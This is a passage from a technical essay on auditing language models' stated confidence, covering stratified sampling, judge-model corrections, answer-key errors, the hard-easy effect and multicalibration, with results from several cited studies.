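Choi and colleagues use confidence in a safer way. They sort the answers into five bands (0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on), merge any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour, and draw a random sample within each band. The estimate of overall accuracy weights each band by its size:

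$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is band $j$'s share of all the answers and $\hat\theta_j$ is the share of that band's checked answers that are correct. Suppose 6,000 of 8,000 answers are in a high band and the other 2,000 are in a low one. The auditor checks 100 from each and finds 90 and 50 correct. Pooling the two samples would give 70%, but the weighted estimate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

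The estimate stays valid when the confidences are wrong because the formula uses them only to sort the answers into bands. If every answer in the high band were stated with 99% confidence, the sample would still show that 90% were correct. Even meaningless confidences would not harm the estimate, since the bands would then be arbitrary groups with about the same accuracy.

The random draw, however, is essential. Suppose an auditor grades 200 of the 8,000 answers and finds 161 correct, but nobody knows how she picked the 200. The other 7,800 could all be wrong or all be right, so her labels prove only that overall accuracy is between 2% and 99.5%.

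The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sum_j (1-f_j)\,\frac{(\pi_j S_j)^2}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of answers checked in the band, $f_j$ the fraction of the band that they make up, and $S_j^2$ the variance of correctness within the band, which is about $\theta_j(1-\theta_j)$. The factor $1-f_j$ falls to zero when the auditor has checked the whole band.

Banding helps if the bands differ in accuracy, because the answers within a band are then more alike than the answers as a whole. Resolution, a term in the Brier score's decomposition, measures how much the bands differ. If the auditor divides $n$ labels among the bands in proportion to their size, the variance is roughly (outcome variance − resolution) / $n$. Banding can therefore reduce the number of labels needed to audit even a badly overconfident system, if its confidences separate right answers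 from wrong ones, but it doesn't help with a calibrated system that says 60% every time.

### How to divide 200 labels

With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean square) in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each band got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when each band got labels in proportion to its size. Under the ideal allocation, it was 2.41 points.

A plain random sample of 200 answers, without bands, would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Dividing the labels in proportion to band size therefore gives the same precision with about a fifth fewer labels. Dividing them equally among the bands is much worse than not using bands and gives the precision of only about 75 randomly chosen labels. GPT-5.5's confidences were concentrated in a few bands, so equal division put too many labels in the nearly empty ones.

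The ideal rule, called *Neyman allocation*, assigns labels to each band in proportion to $\pi_j S_j$, the band's size times the standard deviation of correctness within it. A band where half the answers are correct gets more labels than an equally large band where nearly all are. An auditor can't apply this rule directly, because it requires the accuracies she is trying to estimate. Choi and colleagues could calculate it only because they had the full key, and for GPT-5.5 the improvement over allocation by size was just 0.05 points.

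When the bands differ more in their variability, it may be worth approximating the ideal allocation, for example with a pilot. The auditor checks ten answers from each band, estimates each band's variability, and uses those estimates to allocate the remaining labels. She then has to treat the two stages separately in the calculation, with each pilot answer representing only itself and the second sample representing the rest of the band. Pooling the two samples can bias the estimate, because the pilot results affected how many more answers she checked.

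Other methods don't need a pilot. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a smaller model's uncertainty about the same questions in place of the missing variances. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tests a rule that treats an automatic score $s$ as the probability of a correct answer and takes $s(1-s)$ as the variance. This works when the scores track the variation in human labels, but it can leave too few labels for a stratum that contributes a lot of uncertainty. Overconfidence would cause this problem if the auditor used the system's own confidence as the score. If only 70% of answers in the 95% band were correct, the rule would assume a standard deviation of 0.22 when the real one is 0.46, and would give the band less than half the weight it should. The estimate would still be valid but less precise. *Stratified Prediction-Powered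 Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) makes the same point about a related method, whose guarantee holds whether or not the confidences used to allocate labels are calibrated.

### Calibration needs labels in the sparse bands

The models' confidences were poorly calibrated. On MMLU-Pro, answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate, but several models were strongly overconfident. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, with accuracies between 27.2% and 63.5% and calibration gaps of up to 59.6 points. Even Sonnet 5 had a gap of 10.1 points and an ECE of 0.108. Hardly any of Sonnet 5's calibration error can have come from underconfident bands, because its signed gap is almost as large as its ECE.

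Choi and colleagues measured calibration with the full answer key. For an auditor with only 200 labels, allocating them by band size is a good way to estimate overall accuracy. It is equally good for the overall calibration gap, because the auditor can average the stated confidences of all 8,000 answers without labelling any of them. But a reliability diagram also needs an accurate estimate for each band, and allocation by size leaves the sparse bands with almost no labels. Choi and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, but it follows from their variance formula.

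Suppose 90% of the answers are in the top band, where 85% are correct, and each of the other four bands holds 2.5% of the answers, half of them correct. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall accuracy of 81.5%, which is close to GPT-5.5's. The table shows the standard errors for three ways of dividing 200 labels.

| Allocation | Labels in top band | Labels in each sparse band | Error, overall accuracy | Error, each sparse band |
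|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 180 | 5 | 2.6 points | 22 points |
| Compromise | 136 | 16 | 2.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Equal | 40 | 40 | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |

With five labels, the auditor could not tell whether claims at 30% confidence were true 30% or 60% of the time. The compromise is to allocate labels to each band in proportion to $(\pi_j S_j)^{2/3}$, which minimizes the noise floor of the ECE. This nearly halves the error in the sparse bands and makes the estimate of overall accuracy only 0.2 points less precise.

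The best allocation depends on how people will use the confidences. If a clinic sends every answer below 40% to a doctor, a large calibration error in that range may have little effect. If it discards those answers as probably false, the auditor needs to know how many of them are true. The auditor should then set a minimum number of labels for those bands before distributing the rest by band size.

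### Judge models as imperfect tests

The other way to save human labels is to have a judge model mark the answers. Statistically, a judge is like a medical test with known error rates. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* $\alpha$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge's acceptance rate is

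$$q = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 84% of a system's answers, and human checks have shown that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and 40% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). The corrected accuracy is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80. As a check, if 80 of 100 answers are correct, the judge accepts 76 of them and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, or 84 in total.

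The uncorrected rate is only 4 points too high here, but the error depends on the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. The switch from overstating to understating comes at 75% for a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and at about 89% for the judge in the example above.

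This matters more for calibration than for overall accuracy, because the bands of a reliability diagram have different accuracies. If the example judge graded a perfectly calibrated system, the results would look like this:

| Stated confidence and true share | Share the judge accepts | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.5% | −26.5 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | −17.5 points |
| 70% | 78.5% | −8.5 points |
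| 90% | 89.5% | +0.5 points |
| 98% | 93.9% | +4.1 points |

The system would seem badly underconfident at the low end and somewhat overconfident at the top. The judge could also hide real overconfidence. If only 73% of the claims made at 80% confidence were true, the judge would accept 80% of them, and the system would look perfectly calibrated at that level.

The auditor can apply the correction to each band separately only if the judge's error rates are the same in every band. The rates may differ if, for example, the system and the judge learned the same misconception. The system may then state it with high confidence and the judge may accept it, so the false-positive rate would be highest among the confident answers. To check this, the auditor needs human labels for wrong answers in each band, and wrong answers at high confidence are scarce. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*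 (2026) points out that a similar assumption is necessary when someone measures a judge's error rates on one system and uses them for another.

The correction also becomes unstable when the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are close together, because it divides by their difference. It can even produce impossible results. If the example judge accepted 97% of the answers in some band, the corrected accuracy would be 104%. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), where judges compared pairs of answers, 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval was too. More data would not have fixed this, because the correction's assumptions did not fit the judges. The uncorrected figures remained the study's main results.

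### When a judge saves human labels

An auditor who uses a judge still needs human labels to measure the judge's error rates. Having the judge grade more answers does not reduce the uncertainty about those rates. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels are needed to measure the error rates well enough, and compared this with the number needed to estimate accuracy directly from a random sample with the same precision.

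Using the example judge takes more labels than checking answers directly, although the judge grades 88% of answers correctly. If direct checking takes 200 labels, using the judge takes about 306, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited.

Eight models graded one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of model and judge on each exam. Using a judge required fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. The saving was largest when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, where direct checking would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but using them took four times as many human labels as direct checking. That accuracy is only slightly better than the 80.5% a judge would have achieved by accepting every GPT-5.5 answer, which would have provided no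 information.

The calculation is idealized even for the six favourable pairs. It assumes that the auditor can obtain the best mix of correct and wrong answers for measuring the judge, but she doesn't know which are which until a person has checked them. It also leaves out the cost of running the judge. With that cost included at standard prices, using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama was worthwhile if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the least favourable of the six pairs, the threshold was $21.55.

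However, the poor results are partly due to the correction formula. It uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and doesn't use the estimate of accuracy that a random sample of human-checked answers provides on its own. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both kinds of information. It starts from the judge's acceptance rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the checked sample. A refined version gives the judge less weight the less its verdicts correlate with the truth. With the best weight, it is at least as precise as the human labels alone. For the example judge, this method would need about 128 human labels, compared with 200 without the judge and 306 with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

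The older correction is still useful when the share of correct answers differs between the human-checked set and the set under test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it can remain unbiased in that case, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the shares differ.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments, savings were larger only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. This limit may apply to an audit of the newest system, because there may be no better model to serve as the judge.

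Dorner and colleagues also show why high agreement with human labels is not enough. A judge that agrees with people on 88% of answers can still misestimate overall accuracy by up to 12 points in either direction if all its mistakes go the same way. An auditor therefore also needs the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

### Faulty answer keys look like overconfidence

So far the human label or the answer key has counted as the truth. GPT-5.5's "true" accuracy of 80.54% is its rate of agreement with the MMLU-Pro key, and answer keys contain errors. When a key marks a correct, highly confident answer wrong, the result looks the same as overconfidence.

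Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that automatic grading can mark correct answers wrong. They tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. A program compared each answer with the accepted ones, and the researchers then checked by hand every answer it had marked wrong. Some had failed only because of their wording, such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". In another case the key was wrong. It listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly answered eight.

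The corrections raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 90% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91%. The researchers also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, which brought the figures to 90.9% and 91.9%. Each point of added accuracy reduces the apparent calibration gap by a point. The effect on the Brier score can be larger. If a system gives a correct answer with 95% confidence, marking it wrong raises the penalty for that answer from 0.0025 to 0.9025. Four such grading mistakes in 100 answers add 0.036 to the score, nearly as much as DeepSeek's entire score of 0.042 after the corrections.

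Errors in the answer key distort the audit most at high confidence. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of ten-option questions, chosen at random. A system that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time will score about 96% and look 3 points overconfident. At a true accuracy of 50%, the same key lowers measured accuracy by only about 1.3 points, because half of the faulty entries fall on questions the system got wrong anyway. An auditor can't use such a key to check claims made with 99.9% confidence, however many there are.

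If the auditor knows how often the key is wrong, she can correct for its errors much as she would for a judge's. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that random label errors change each band's measured accuracy but not its average confidence. She can therefore make the correction using the average error rate in each band, without finding the individual errors.

But she can't assume that this rate is the same everywhere. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review the answer keys for 612 medical exam questions that twelve language models had answered. It saw neither the models' answers nor how many models had missed each question. A second reviewer then tried to defend each flagged key, and the flag stood only if the defence failed.

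| Questions | Reviewed | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| Random sample of those all twelve solved | 60 | 0 |

Of the 65 flagged keys in the first row, the reviewers considered 18 plainly wrong and one outdated. The others belonged to questions that were ambiguous or had a second, equally good answer. Without the 125 flagged questions, every model's accuracy was two to three points higher. No clinician has confirmed these verdicts, and a reviewing model may share misconceptions with the models that took the exams, so some of the flagged keys may be right.

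Questions that every model misses seem to be the best place to look for confident errors, but in this audit most of them had doubtful answer keys. Rechecking only those questions would bias the audit. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so their corrections could raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. Any wrong answer that matched a faulty key stayed in the data as correct. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a test about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but, according to the original key, incorrectly. This finds errors efficiently but leaves the error rate of the whole key unknown. To estimate that rate, the auditor has to recheck a random sample that includes answers marked right, without showing the reviewers the system's confidence. Even the 60 medical questions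 with no flags show only that the rate of detectable key errors among questions all twelve models solved is probably below 5%.

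## Calibration by type of claim: eleven language models on six question sets

Correct labels and a random sample make an audit's overall result trustworthy, but that result can still hide large errors on particular types of claim. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured how the calibration of eleven models differed across six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance.

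The models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other six are chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions it gave a probability for every option, and the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as its answer. They kept only the questions that all eleven models answered in a usable form.

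Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points. Averages calculated from the study's results for each model and question set are lower (81% and 72% if every question counts equally), but the gap is the same. The table averages those results over the eleven models.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
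| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Estimating a person's age at death | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

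For HaluEval, "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were true.

The models were underconfident on the two sets that were easiest for them and overconfident on the rest. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions. On a test with 54% of its questions from BoolQ and 46% from SAT-EN, the average model would have had a gap of about zero.

Averaging over models also hides differences between them. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%, so no model scored close to the average of 58.6%. Those seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points, while GPT-o3, which got 97% right, was underconfident by 15. Although the eleven models together were overconfident, GPT-o3's confidence was either below its accuracy or within two points of it on every question set.

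All six question sets are in English, but calibration can also vary with language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on English, such as LLaMA3, are calibrated only in English, while multilingual models such as Aya are overconfident in every language tested.

### LifeEval: questions with known probabilities

The question sets differ in topic and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model estimates his age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is correct to within five years. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

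The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and age $i$, these give the probability $q_i$ that a person who reaches that age dies at it. Someone who has reached age $a$ lives to age $i$ with probability

$$S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

and the probability that an estimate of $k$ years is within $r$ years of the truth is

$$p(k,r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

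A margin of one year covers only three possible ages at death, while a margin of 20 years covers 41.

This removes the usual obstacles to checking a single claim. An auditor can compare a stated confidence of 35% with a true value of 10% without waiting for outcomes, and chance doesn't add noise to the comparison. The reference class problem doesn't arise because the question specifies the class, such as American men who have reached 25. The true values are calculated on the assumption that death rates stay at the levels in the 2022 table. The researchers had planned to mark each answer only as inside or outside the true range, and they list the change among their departures from the preregistered plan.

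On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between the two margins, confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82, so confidence rose about 0.56 points for each percentage point of true probability. If this relationship were linear, the models would be overconfident when the true probability is below about 66% and underconfident when it is above.

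### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and on easy questions it turns into underconfidence. Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If confidence follows accuracy as

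$$\text{confidence} = a + b \times \text{accuracy}, \qquad b<1$$

then the gap is $a-(1-b)\times\text{accuracy}$, which is largest where accuracy is lowest. No vanity or wishful thinking is necessary.

On this account, a hard-easy effect need not mean that a system is miscalibrated. Suppose a system can't tell which of its claims are harder than they look, so it gives every claim 80% confidence. If 80% of the claims are true, the system is calibrated, though it lacks resolution. But when an auditor who knows how hard each claim is sorts them by difficulty, the system will appear overconfident on the hard claims and underconfident on the easy ones.

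The effect can also appear by chance if the auditor uses the system's own errors to decide which questions are hard. A calibrated system that makes 25 claims at 80% confidence on each of many topics will get 72% right on some topics and 88% on others by luck. If she calls the first group hard and the second easy, she will find 8 points of overconfidence on the hard topics and 8 points of underconfidence on the easy ones.

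LifeEval rules out both of these explanations. Each question includes the margin, so the models have the information they need, and the difficulty comes from the life tables rather than the models' mistakes. Random errors in the stated confidence would also largely average out over the roughly 190 questions at each margin. The models adjust their confidence for difficulty, but not enough.

The models vary widely in how much their confidence responds to difficulty. Michael and colleagues calculated the best possible chance of success on each question, defined difficulty as one minus that chance, and regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. If a model's estimates are close to the best possible ones, a coefficient of 0 means its confidence fully follows difficulty, and a coefficient of 1 means its confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996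 and an average confidence of about 80%. The average coefficient was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

A mean confidence close to the mean score can hide a moderate effect. On LifeEval, GPT-o3's mean confidence was 54.1% and its mean score was 54.3%. But its coefficient was 0.189, so the regression line puts it about 9 points overconfident on questions where the best answer has a 10% chance of being right, and about 7 points underconfident where that chance is 95%.

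The reasoning models' advantage may come partly from memory, because the life tables are public. A judge model found strong evidence of specific table values in at least 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. The hard-easy effect remained in the answers without such evidence. GPT-o3's coefficient rose to 0.412 in this subset, which included only 36 of its answers.

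Michael and colleagues do not think difficulty explains all of the overconfidence. A system may have no sign that it lacks relevant knowledge, so it can't lower its confidence to account for the gap. Other tests have also found that confidence barely changes with accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models answered 10,000 reasoning problems, and most average confidences were above 90% although accuracy varied considerably between models. The exam audit by Choi and colleagues showed that newer models can be overconfident too.

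### A gap of zero over 1,000 claims

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, all at 80% confidence. Of the 900 routine claims, 740 are true (82.2%), but of the 100 critical claims, such as those about dangerous drug interactions, only 60 are true. In total, 800 of the 1,000 claims are true, so the calibration gap is zero. Because there is only one confidence level, the ECE is also zero, and the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal.

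The miscalibration barely affects the Brier score either. The score is 0.160, and correcting the confidences to 82.2% and 60% would lower it only to about 0.156. The critical claims are too few for their 20-point error to change the average much.

A random check of 100 claims will include about ten critical ones. If the system were calibrated on these, eight would be true on average. An auditor who flags the system when five or fewer are true would wrongly flag a calibrated system about 3% of the time. But if only 60% of the system's critical claims are true, the auditor would flag it only about 37% of the time.

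If the auditor uses the same 100 labels on the critical claims, she finds 60 true where she expected 80. A calibrated system would fall that far short by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 audits. If she split the labels equally between critical and routine claims and accepted a false alarm rate of 3%, she would still catch the problem about 90% of the time and have 50 labels for the routine claims.

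### Predicting whether an AI agent will succeed

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) found the same kind of concentration in predictions about AI agents. Testing a coding agent is expensive because each run takes many steps, so an evaluator may want to stop a run once its outcome looks certain. The paper audited the confidence of a statistical model, separate from the agent, that predicts the result while the run is in progress. One part of the model estimates the probability that the agent will solve the task, and another estimates the probability that it will fail. The evaluator stops the run as soon as either probability reaches 95%.

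The data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. To find out whether the predictor worked on unfamiliar agents, Cao tested it on each agent after training it on the other nine. The predictor stopped 2,822 runs early. Across all ten agents, its confidence exceeded the share of correct predictions by 1.9 points for predicted successes and 10.6 points for predicted failures.

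Some of the error arises because agents differ in how often they succeed. Cao corrected for this by multiplying the predicted odds of success by the ratio of the held-out agent's odds to the training agents' odds. For example, if the held-out agent solves 60% of its tasks (odds of 1.5) and the training agents solved 75% (odds of 3), the ratio is one half. A prediction of 96% has odds of 24, so it becomes 12, or about 92%. This correction is only diagnostic, because it requires the held-out agent's actual success rate.

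After the correction, the pooled gaps fell to 1.7 points for successes and 4.2 for failures. But three of the 20 combinations of agent and prediction type still had gaps above 10 points:

| Agent | Prediction | Early decisions | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Success | 235 | 18.6 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Failure | 61 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failure | 41 | 11.1 | 10.5 |

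Gemini 3 Pro is not on the list because the correction did not work for it. All of its test runs succeeded, so its odds of success were infinite. The predictor had wrongly stopped 25 of those runs as near-certain failures.

About a tenth of the early success predictions were for GPT-5 mini, the same share that critical claims had in the example above. Before the correction, almost all of the pooled gap for successes came from this agent. The predictions for the other nine agents together were off by only about 0.2 points.

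Two of the three large gaps are based on 61 and 41 decisions, and small groups can look badly calibrated by chance. Cao therefore ran a second test that left out each of the 45 pairs of agents in turn and applied a single predictor to both agents. GPT-5 mini's median gap was 13.8 points over nine pairings, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 11.1 over eight. Both agents' gaps were positive in every pairing. These repetitions vary the training data but reuse the same agent's runs, so they are not independent confirmations. In the typical pair, the two agents' gaps differed by only 1.8 points for successes and 3.9 for failures, below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a widespread problem.

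The two persistent errors are established only for SWE-bench Verified, because results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not confirm them. On TerminalBench, the predictor made no early success predictions for GPT-5 mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times, with a gap of 6.2 points and a confidence interval from −10.9 to 25.6, which includes zero.

### Why to choose the strata before seeing the outcomes

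An audit with many strata gives chance many opportunities to produce an alarming result. If an auditor tests 20 strata independently, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm for a calibrated system is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The *Bonferroni correction* limits false alarms across many tests by dividing the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests. With 20 strata, each test gets a false alarm rate of 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate just under 5%.

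The correction makes small strata even less informative. In the 1,000-claim example, an auditor who checked ten critical claims would now report a problem only if three or fewer were true, and her chance of catching the problem would drop from 37% to about 5%. Checking all 100 critical claims would still reveal it, even if she were testing a thousand strata.

She can apply the correction only if she knows how many strata she might have tested. If she looks at the outcomes first and then notices that claims about children's doses look poorly calibrated, she has in effect tested every subject that could have stood out. As with Dawid's test days, whether a claim belongs to a stratum must depend only on what was known before the outcome.

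The auditor can define strata by topic, difficulty, language or the severity of an error before labelling begins, and record them in writing. If she notices a suspicious pattern later, she can test it on new claims. Preregistration also lets readers distinguish planned tests from later ideas. Michael and colleagues describe their comparison of the hard-easy effect across the existing question sets as post hoc. LifeEval, which they designed to vary difficulty, provides stronger evidence for the effect.

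### Multicalibration

Separate checks can reveal errors in the listed strata, but correcting one stratum may upset another if they overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger condition, *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A system is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group $g$ in the collection and every confidence level $s$,

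$$P(y=1 \mid p=s,\ \text{claim in } g) = s$$

A claim can belong to several groups at once, such as medical claims, critical claims and claims in Spanish.

No real system meets this condition exactly. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use an approximate version. For each group they average the squared calibration error over the confidence levels and require that

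$$K(g) = \sum_s P(p=s\mid g)\,\bigl(s-P(y=1\mid p=s,g)\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)}$$

where $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all claims and $\alpha$ sets the strictness.

Dividing by $\mu(g)$ makes the limit looser for rare groups. In the 1,000-claim example, the critical claims have $K=0.2^2=0.04$ and $\mu=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.005$, the limit is $0.005/0.1=0.05$, so the system would count as approximately multicalibrated even though it is 20 points overconfident on every critical claim. Anyone relying on such a guarantee for a rare group needs to choose an $\alpha$ small enough for that group.

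A simple algorithm can make an existing system's confidences multicalibrated:

1. For each combination of a group and a confidence level $s$, find the share $u$ of claims that are true and calculate $w(s-u)^2$, where $w$ is the combination's share of all claims.
2. Take the combination with the largest value and change the confidence of its claims from $s$ to $u$.
3. Repeat until every group is within its limit.

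Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly $w(s-u)^2$, the amount those claims' miscalibration had added. The score can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop. In the 1,000-claim example, correcting the critical claims would lower the score by $0.1\times0.2^2=0.004$, and correcting the routine ones would lower it by about 0.0004. The algorithm would first lower the probability given to the critical claims to 60%, and then raise that of the routine ones to 82.2% if the limit were strict enough.

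When groups overlap, the algorithm may have to return to claims it has already changed. If 80% confidence were accurate for critical medical claims but too high for other critical claims, lowering the confidence of all critical claims would make the medical ones underconfident. The algorithm would then detect the error in the medical group and correct it too.

### The labels that many groups require

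An auditor estimates the shares $u$ from labelled claims, so more groups require more labels. The table shows how many labels the auditor needs to be 95% confident that every estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true share. It assumes independent claims and true shares of about 80%, and uses a Bonferroni correction. A "cell" is one combination of a group and a confidence level.

| Cells | Labels per cell | Random claims, if the rarest cell is 10% of them | Random claims, if it is 1% |
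|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| 20 | 585 | 5,850 | 58,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,053 | 10,530 | 105,300 |

Going from 20 cells to 1,000 less than doubles the number of labels needed per cell, because each claim can count towards several groups and the correction grows slowly. Rarity matters much more, since a cell that is ten times as rare needs ten times as many random claims unless the auditor can sample it separately. If the groups do not overlap, adding groups also makes them smaller, so the total number of labels grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

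Rarity also limits the theoretical guarantees. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups, but the result does not cover arbitrarily small groups. After running the algorithm, the auditor also needs new labels to test the predictor, because the algorithm's corrections fit the chance variation in the labels it used.

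According to *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), industry was slow to adopt multicalibration because users had to specify the groups by hand, the algorithms did not scale, and the corrections could worsen other measures of performance. Finding groups that nobody thought to list is a problem in itself. The paper's method is now part of hundreds of models in use at Meta.

Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to answers from Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They took confidences from a separate predictor of whether each answer was correct, and corrected them by topic. They then added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier statement or checked a step. A language model assigned the answers to these groups.

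Their example from computer security shows that correction by topic can miss miscalibration within a topic. Among new answers with 70 to 80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor looked calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

The wider results agree with the example topic, which is weak evidence on its own because it was chosen as an illustration. On four question sets, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score on new answers by 4.5 to 15.0% compared with correction by topic alone, while calibration by topic stayed about the same. Using only the reasoning groups also improved calibration across topics, even though the method had no topic information. Extra groups help only if they identify errors that the existing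 groups miss.

### How the auditor asks for confidence

Results by type of claim also depend on how the auditor obtains the confidences. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. The researchers tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers were wrong.

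Confidence was measured in three ways: as the probability the model gave to the word "true", as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". On average, confidence was 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 points higher, respectively, when the answer was presented as the model's own than when it was presented as the user's. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's.

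The method of measuring confidence affected calibration as much as the source of the answer did. The larger Llama 3.1 model had an expected calibration error of 0.11 when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with phrases.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept even more of the test fixed. They compared the confidence a model states with its *token confidence*, the probability it gives to the words of its answer. They kept the answer, its label and the stated confidence the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated the token confidence. They did this for all 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets.

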